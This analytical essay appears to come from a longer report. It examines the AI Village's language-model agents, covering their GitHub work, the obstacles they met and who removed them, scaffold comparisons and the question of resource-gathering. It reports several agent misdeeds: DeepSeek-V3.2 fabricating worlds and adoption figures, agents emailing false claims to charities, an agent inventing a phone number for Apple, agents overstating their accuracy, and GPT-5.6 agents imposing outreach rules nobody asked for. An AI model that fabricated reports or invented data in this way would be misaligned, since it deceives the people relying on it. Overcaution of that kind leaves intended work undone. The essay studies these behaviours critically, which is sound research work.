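Working in a code repository suits language models because they can do nearly all of it by typing commands, whereas sharing a Google Doc means finding and clicking buttons. Tekofsky describes graphical interfaces as a weak point for agents and expects them to do better at tasks that involve only text. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't see a screen, could still correct dates in the agents' shared history of the Village.

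Access is also simpler on GitHub, because the agents all belong to the Village's organisation and don't have to share each new file separately. Failed commands often come with a reason, such as an error on line 11. o3 used such messages to repair a small program that fetches NASA's astronomy picture of the day, fixing one fault after another until the 14th automatic run succeeded.

Agents can also test their work automatically. On 29 May 2026, five agents and a temporary "leader", a version of Kimi they had trained for the role, built a set of coordination tools in one repository. AI Digest publishes the leader's memory of that day. Claude Opus 4.8 found at least five examples in the instructions that didn't work. It corrected them and added a test that runs every example, so similar mistakes would show up immediately. It also merged its changes three times with edits that Gemini 3.5 Flash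 and Kimi K2.6 had made to the same page. By the end of the day, all 41 tests passed.

The agents did not work well on GitHub at first. They spent the last day of the poverty goal, in October 2025, on a wrongly indented line that they knew how to fix but couldn't upload the correction for. Better models account for some of the later progress, and there is no comparison of the same agents using both systems.

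Access confused the agents again on 17 February 2026, when about half of them insisted that a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) existed and the other half couldn't see it. This time the group worked out the cause. According to AI Digest's machine summary, only agents that had logged in could see the pull request.

### A handbook and a museum

On 18 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 built the Village Operations Handbook, a guide to how the agents work, with 46 sections and about 16,500 lines. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed the last section, but it failed to upload and no error appeared. Five agents noticed the failure in the final nine minutes of the day.

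The handbook was out of date by the next day. Agents could switch on GitHub Pages, a feature that turns a repository into a public website, for any repository they had created, but they had believed that only the organisers could do this. Opus 4.6 then had to correct 18 of the handbook's files, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed seven attempts to fix one section. The Village was less than 11 months old, although AI Digest calls the belief a year-long misconception. By 20 February, 35 of the agents' 36 sites were online.

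More than a dozen agents compiled a log of the Village's history. To avoid conflicts in the shared file, they reserved entry numbers in the chat before adding anything and downloaded the latest version before each upload. The log grew from 276 to 487 events on 20 February. The starting figure is doubtful, because the summary that gives these figures also gives a total of 93 at the end of the previous day.

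Many of the first entries had dates in January 2025, before the Village existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated the dates from the day numbers, and the agents announced that the dates were 100% accurate. GPT-5.2 then found five days with conflicting dates, and others corrected them.

From this log, the agents made an illustrated timeline, a diagram of which agents had worked together, and a directory of all their websites. Most of the agents in the Village spent most of a day on this work, and AI Digest compares the result to a museum.

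Sonnet 4.6, which had joined that week, wrote 52 essays in two days, mainly about problems that groups of AI agents have. In the 30th, it argued that the Village needed a synthesis of the existing essays more than a new one, and it then wrote that synthesis, followed by 22 more essays.

### Worlds too large to explore

By April 2026 most agents could put a website online within hours, but some of these sites grew so large that a visitor could see only a tiny part. On 27 April the organisers asked each agent to build an interactive world online where visitors could leave a permanent mark. Most agents used GitHub's public issue pages for the marks, so visitors needed a GitHub account, just as the park cleanup volunteers had needed one in February.

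According to AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026), within days Sonnet 4.6's world had 70,000 places to visit and Claude Opus 4.5's had 600,000 "secrets". The machine summary doesn't give visitor numbers for either site. GitHub never rebuilt GPT-5.2's site properly, so the agent relied on workarounds throughout the goal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's world never went online.

DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to get the other agents to connect their worlds to a system it was designing. It made up several worlds, reported how many agents had adopted the system, and issued an "Emergency Broadcast" when some declined. The script the agents were supposed to install kept producing a "not found" error.

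AI Digest reports that when the 2026 fundraiser ended, GPT-5.4 changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of campaign pages. AI Digest's list of the agents' projects now directs readers to GitLab for the full collection, so the agents or the organisers have apparently moved or copied the repositories there.

### Records that nobody opens

The agents also use their repositories to leave messages for themselves, including handoff notes, personal essays and poems. Opus 4.5 has a repository of "continuity capsules", files meant to preserve information outside its regular memory. Kozobarich sees in this "something like an archival panic", and finds that the agents seldom go back to what they have written. They write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and they relearn lessons they have already recorded. The tool for searching the Village's history hasn't solved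 this, because agents often don't use it.

Kozobarich bases this on long observation and doesn't give a count. Git doesn't record who reads a file, but researchers with access to the Village dataset could check how often agents opened the handbook, since the data includes their individual steps at the computer. Events after 29 May fit her account, though. One of that day's tools was a shared task list, which lets an agent claim a job so that others don't start it too. Two weeks later, four of the agents that had built it kept writing the same files as each other while preparing the San Francisco showcase.

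The scaffold helps explain this, because it includes an agent's memory in every prompt but not a file on GitHub. To use the file, the agent has to know that it exists, realise that it would help, and open it. The temporary leader, for example, had opened the Village's website and seen its own screen live. It thought the screen belonged to another agent that was stuck, and kept clicking to help. Afterwards it wrote in its memory that it must never open that page again, so it saw the warning whenever it chose an action. If the warning had been in the handbook, the agent would have had to look it up before opening the page.

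A note in memory pointing to the file would help, but the agent may drop that note when it shortens its memory. Binksmith has observed that an agent can forget its own Twitter account in the same way. He adds that an agent may come across a reminder of something it has forgotten, either from another agent or in an old coding project, so the repositories can help even when nobody consults them on purpose.

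Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account was called @LeagueOfLLMs in August 2025 and had 476 followers, according to AI Digest. Unless Claude 3.7 Sonnet later renamed it, the agents that looked for @claude_37_ before the park cleanup were searching for the wrong name because the reminder was wrong.

### What simulated agents did with their notes

Kozobarich compares the Village with an experiment by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. In *TerraLingua* (2026), they put 20 agents in a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares and watched what the agents did with texts left by others. Each agent had to find food and lived for at most 100 turns. It could have offspring, send messages to agents nearby, and leave texts on the grid. Its memory held only a short note, but a text could outlast its author. Any agent that stepped onto the same square could read, change, take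 or destroy the text.

The researchers compared eight versions of this world, running each five times for up to 3,000 turns. In one version, agents could write texts but nobody could see them afterwards. Claude models then analysed the logs to look for groups of agents and trace which texts built on earlier ones.

On average, 41% of the agents in a text's own community read it, compared with 6% of those outside. This shows that agents used each other's texts, but the gap is partly a result of how the researchers defined communities. They grouped agents by how often they met, talked and exchanged things, including texts, and an agent had to be on the right square to read a text. Agents that lived near each other would therefore tend to be in the same community and read the same texts.

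In the standard version, agents repeatedly extended earlier texts, with the longest chains averaging 175 steps. When agents couldn't see the texts, the chains were necessarily short, but the agents also divided labour less, had less collective memory, and wrote an average of 3.3 texts each instead of 5.3. Yet these populations survived longer, for about 2,250 turns compared with 1,670. The researchers suggest this was because the agents had less to think about.

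Letting agents see their last 20 turns instead of one didn't help. Those populations lasted about 755 turns, and their agents wrote fewer texts. The researchers conclude that storing knowledge in the shared world is better than giving each agent more to remember. This conclusion may not apply to the Village, because the simulated agents ran on a fairly small model that may have handled long prompts badly.

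Kozobarich thinks the Village has the same problem as the simulated agents in one version of TerraLingua, whose texts went unused. But those agents couldn't see the texts, while the Village's agents can open their files and usually don't. In the other versions, an agent that stepped onto a text automatically got its contents in the next prompt. The closest equivalent in the Village would be for the scaffold to show an agent the relevant handbook page when it starts a task.

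That would only help if the page were correct. In a later run, Cognizant (2026) planted a joke scripture with six commandments for ranking well with language models, and the agents turned it into an ethical framework. The Village's agents had trusted o3's empty mailing-list file just as readily.

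## How often people, platforms and verification checks decided the result

The table below lists 26 accounts, pages and files from the Village's goals, in roughly chronological order. These items have the best documentation of what went wrong and who fixed it. In the second column, "Agent" means that an agent registered with an outside service itself, or tried to, and "Supplied" means that the item belonged to an account the organisers had provided. Where an agent met several obstacles, the table gives the one that delayed it longest or ended the attempt. "None known" means that the item worked, but the sources contain no record of anyone using it after its goal ended.

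| Item | Identity | Obstacle | Removed by | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's JustGiving page, April 2025 | Agent | Check: "not a robot" box | Unknown | None known |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account, April 2025 | Agent | None lasting | – | Yes |
| o1's Twitter login, April 2025 | Agent | Check: code by text message | Nobody | Never worked |
| o1's Reddit account, April 2025 | Agent | Check: suspended for being a bot | Nobody | Lost |
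| Shared Google Drive files, spring 2025 | Supplied | Unclear: "Page Not Found" | Miller, in part | Yes |
| RSVP form for the story event, June 2025 | Supplied | Mistake: links that didn't open | Viewers | None known |
| o3's Partiful invitation, June 2025 | Agent | Check: code by text message | Nobody | Never worked |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's Twitter account, June 2025 | Agent | Mistake: tweeted a password | Nobody | Briefly |
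| Claude Opus 4's Printful store, July 2025 | Binksmith | Site: unexplained limit on store names | A viewer | Briefly |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Printful store, July 2025 | Binksmith | Check: CAPTCHA | Viewers | Briefly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's Printful store, July 2025 | Binksmith | Mistake: misclicks | Miller | Briefly |
| o3's Redbubble account, summer 2025 | Agent | Check: CAPTCHA | Nobody | Never worked |
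| Claude Opus 4's Telegraph articles, July 2025 | None needed | None | – | None known |
| Global Data Mosaic form, August 2025 | Supplied | Mistake: wrong link | Miller | None known |
| Typeform survey, September 2025 | Agent | Site: ten free responses | Miller, who paid | None known |
| o3's Hacker News account, September 2025 | Agent | Check: audio puzzle | Nobody | Never worked |
| Reddit posts for the benefits screener, October 2025 | Agent | Site: network block | Nobody | Never worked |
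| Five personal websites on Netlify, October 2025 | Agent | Site: password on new sites | The agents | None known |
| Grok 4's personal website, October 2025 | Agent | Mistake: couldn't operate its tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.5's Substack blog, November 2025 | Agent | None recorded | – | Yes |
| Devoe Park files, February 2026 | Supplied | Mistake: wrong address | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes |
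| Every.org donation page, April 2026 | Agent | None recorded | – | None known |
| GPT-5.4's YouTube channel, April 2026 | Supplied | Mistake: assumed it wasn't allowed | Minuteandone | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's Moltbook account, spring 2026 | AliKelDev vouched | Check: a human had to verify it | AliKelDev | None known |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's Hashnode post, April 2026 | Agent | Site: deleted it under its guidelines | Nobody | Lost |
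| Artifact Wall for the showcase, June 2026 | Supplied | None | – | None known |

### Counting the columns

Agents registered, or tried to register, 15 of the 26 items themselves. Six belonged to supplied accounts, three were shops that relied on Binksmith's details, and one needed a volunteer to vouch for the agent. Only Telegraph required no identity. Even the 15 were not fully independent, because the organisers supplied the only email addresses the agents are known to have had.

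Five items met no lasting obstacle. The other 21 break down like this:

| Obstacle | Items | People removed it | Agents removed it | Nobody did | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification check | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Badly designed or restrictive site | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent's own mistake | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Of the 12 obstacles that someone clearly removed, people removed nine and agents removed three. All three of the agents' successes came after the summer of 2025, and in one of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet did Grok 4's work for it. The organisers made their last repair in September 2025. In the two later cases where a person helped, the helper was an outsider.

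Five items stayed useful after their goal ended, and four lasted only a few more days. Ten have no known later use, and seven either never worked or disappeared.

These 26 items aren't a random sample, so the proportions don't apply to everything the agents made. The sources focus on problems, especially funny ones, and rarely describe a website that went online without incident. By February 2026 the agents had 35 working sites on GitHub, but the sources describe almost none of them in any detail. Twenty of the 26 items come from 2025, when the models were weaker. The items also aren't independent, since three concern Printful and two concern Reddit. About half rely mainly on machine-generated summaries.

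No agent in the table clearly passed a check alone, but the table also leaves out a probable exception. When the agents joined Substack in November 2025, some probably got past its checks without help.

Blocking an account did not always stop the agents from reaching their goal. The text-message code stopped o3's Partiful invitation, but 23 people came to the park anyway. The network block on Reddit had a much larger effect. It ended the agents' plan for promoting the benefits screener, so they turned to email, where nothing checked who they were or what they claimed, and sent dozens of false claims to charities.

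### Three kinds of trouble that agents called bugs

Agents often blame broken software for all their difficulties, but different obstacles need different responses. If a site requires a code from a phone, an agent without a phone gains nothing by trying again. If a site limits free accounts or blocks a whole network, the agent can look for another site or someone willing to pay. If the agent has copied the wrong link, it only needs the right one, which Miller could supply in a single chat message.

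The checks in the table mostly worked as their owners intended. For example, Reddit correctly suspended o1 for being a bot. That seems to be neither a fault in Reddit nor evidence that o1 wrote bad comments.

Site problems are harder to separate from agents' mistakes. Claude Opus 4 lost more than an hour because its store's name was too long and the site didn't give a clear error message. The table counts this as a site problem. Counting it as a mistake would change the totals from seven mistakes and five site problems to eight and four.

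The agents once tried to measure this themselves. On 3 September 2025, during a debating tournament, Binksmith told them that almost all the "bugs" they had reported were misclicks or misunderstandings, and asked them to start from a strong presumption of operator error. They continued anyway, and two days later Claude Opus 4.1 announced that the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had tested, which it said strongly supported Binksmith's view. The figure comes from a machine-generated summary, AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*.

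That summary treats the 48% as operator errors without enough evidence. The figure is an agent's own count, and the summary doesn't give the number of bugs or explain how the agents tested them. A real fault may be intermittent and not appear on a second attempt, while a mistake will reappear for as long as the agent keeps making it. Opus 4's store name, for example, would have failed every time and been counted among the 52% that looked genuine. The true share of mistakes could therefore be well above or below 48%. Binksmith's "almost all" is less precise but probably closer, because he could compare the reports with what had happened on the agents' screens.

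Agents can also make the opposite error of treating a real fault as an excuse. Kozobarich describes a game in which the agents tried to identify saboteurs among themselves. One agent had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. An organiser explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

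### Would better software around the models help?

The agent that lost that vote was a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in different software from the rest. The organisers had put it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, to find out whether their own scaffold was limiting the models. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. Binksmith concludes that the Village scaffold is unlikely to be limiting the models much, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

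This is useful evidence against the idea that poor scaffolding was the main reason the agents failed, but it is only an impression. Binksmith doesn't report any scores, or any tasks that both copies attempted under the same conditions. There was also only one copy in each scaffold, and each built up its own memory. Tekofsky points out that in the Village, a model's tendencies can't be separated from those an agent has picked up through its memory. The two copies also worked alongside the same agents, so one could benefit from the other's discoveries or be misled by the same false rumours.

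We also can't draw conclusions about older models from this comparison. Opus 4.5 was one of the more capable agents of its time, and weaker agents made most of the mistakes in the table. The organisers removed Grok 4 because it couldn't work out how to call the scaffold's tools, but it might have done much better with software that suited it.

Software built for one kind of task could help more than another general-purpose scaffold. Binksmith gives the example of Pokémon, which models play far better when a programmer gives them tools for reading the game's state. Tekofsky suggests that an agent able to send email through a direct connection might still struggle with Gmail's buttons. Better tools of this kind could plausibly have prevented four of the seven mistakes in the table: the broken RSVP links, the wrong link to the Mosaic form, Gemini's misclicks and Grok 4's trouble with its website.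 They wouldn't have stopped Gemini from tweeting a password or corrected GPT-5.4's belief that it couldn't open a YouTube channel.

They also would not have got o3 onto Partiful. A phone number and a payment card might have removed three of the obstacles in the table, without any change to the models or the scaffold. But a person who gives an agent these things is lending it an identity, as Binksmith did for the shops.

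Researchers could make a better comparison using the records the organisers have released. AI Digest lists about 245,000 messages from agents that used the Claude Code scaffold. They could pick goals that both copies of Opus 4.5 pursued and count how often each finished a task, asked for help or reported something that hadn't happened.

The organisers have also tried giving a Village goal to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that it is typically about as effective as the whole group. If that holds up, adding agents does little to overcome these obstacles, which makes sense when a check stops every agent.

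### What "setup-only" leaves out

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing AI agents on a few long, messy, real-world tasks and closely studying what the agents do. It surveys ten such projects from February 2025 to March 2026, and lists the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", while other projects have labels such as "monitoring" or "collaborative".

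The label "setup-only" fits the organisers' intentions and many of the agents' failures, but it is a poor description of how the agents succeeded. In 17 of the 26 cases, the sources don't record anyone removing an obstacle after the organisers had set up the agents' computers and accounts, but the agent failed in eight of those 17. People helped with nine of the 18 items that either met no lasting obstacle or got past one.

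The survey's account is least accurate for the first five months, when viewers could write in the chat and the agents raised most of their charity money, held the story event and opened their shops. It also leaves out Miller's repairs in August and September 2025, which fall within the survey's period. The survey could not have covered the rule, introduced in April 2026, that the organisers must approve messages to strangers. Since then, people have regularly helped decide what the agents may do, even if they rarely help with the work itself.

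The label also doesn't fit the paper's own definition well. One of its five criteria for an open-world evaluation is that people may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, "beyond merely setting up the environment". Kapoor and colleagues don't require a project to meet every criterion, so the Village can still qualify. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper, so the label probably reflects the organisers' view of the project rather than an outsider's independent judgement. The paper also gives the cost as about $50,000 a year, less than half of what Binksmith's monthly figure for June 2026 implies. The Village had grown in the meantime, so both figures could be right.

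The paper's own experiment recorded human help more carefully. The researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They gave it a computer and Google, GitHub and Apple accounts, and said it could freely hand obstacles such as CAPTCHAs to a human. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

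People stepped in five times. Four were due to security restrictions, a final approval before release, or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was due to a mistake by the agent, which couldn't find login details it already had. In the Village table, mistakes account for four of the nine obstacles that people removed. The difference may reflect a newer model and a better-prepared task, since the researchers had done two practice runs. One successful app is also very little to generalise from.

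The agent also had no phone number to enter in Apple's review form, so it made one up from a range reserved for fiction. Apple still approved the app. An invented number would not have worked for o3 on Partiful, which sent a code to the phone. Because some websites don't verify the information they require, the number of checks an agent "passed" may partly measure how willing it was to invent an answer.

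Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people intervene, because a headline result can otherwise overstate what the agent did alone. The Village has no published record of this kind, but its dataset includes people's chat messages, and a researcher could label each one as help, distraction or neither. Help that arrived by email or in comments on other websites, as much of it did after August 2025, would be harder to find.

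### Do the agents gather resources or follow suggestions?

Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to collect money, accounts and influence because these help with almost any goal, a tendency they call instrumental convergence. The best evidence for it in the Village is that, according to AI Digest, the agents tried to open phone and calling accounts in June 2025 as a precaution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account also fits this idea, because the agent opened it for a fundraiser and then used it to find a host for the story event and participants for an experiment.

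The other reading is that agents do whatever their goal and the people around them suggest, and then forget about it. On this view, the phone accounts were an overenthusiastic response to a library not answering its email. Gemini later tried to get into TextNow when the agents had no one left to call, but that may only mean that its memory still listed the task. No source mentions an agent going back to any of these accounts for a later goal, which is odd if they were meant as a reserve.

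How agents later used the items in the table mostly supports this second reading. Some have forgotten that they have a Twitter account, although an agent that valued accounts as resources would have a reason to keep track of them. When agents did return to something, it was usually because they had a new goal. Claude Opus 4.5's blog had 98 subscribers after its first week and only 106 when Tekofsky reviewed the year in early 2026. It later reached about 2,000, after the organisers told the agent in July to get as many subscribers as it could.

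An agent that stops using an account hasn't necessarily forgotten it, however. In August 2026, the comments at the top of Gemini 3.1 Pro's EA Forum profile were four months old. By then it needed the organisers' permission to post there, and readers had made it clear that they didn't want its updates, so its silence could equally mean that it was following the rules.

Some newer agents, the GPT-5.6 models, restrict their own outreach more tightly than their instructions require, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), a post by the organisers. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents. The post compares the Village with OpenAI agents that had drifted from their assigned tasks. The organisers say they have not seen Village agents abandon a stated goal to pursue resources or other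 useful means for the group as a whole, but that a closer look at the data might find this.

That leaves open whether an individual agent has done so for itself, and it is weak evidence about agents trained differently. The organisers don't reward or select the Village's agents for reaching their goals, so the agents are under less pressure to gather whatever might help than a system trained on its results would be.

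Researchers could use the dataset to test the two readings, because each computer session has a stated purpose. They could find every attempt to open an account and check whether the agent needed it for its current task. Accounts that agents opened without an immediate need, then kept and used across several goals, would be much better evidence of resource gathering than the phone accounts are.
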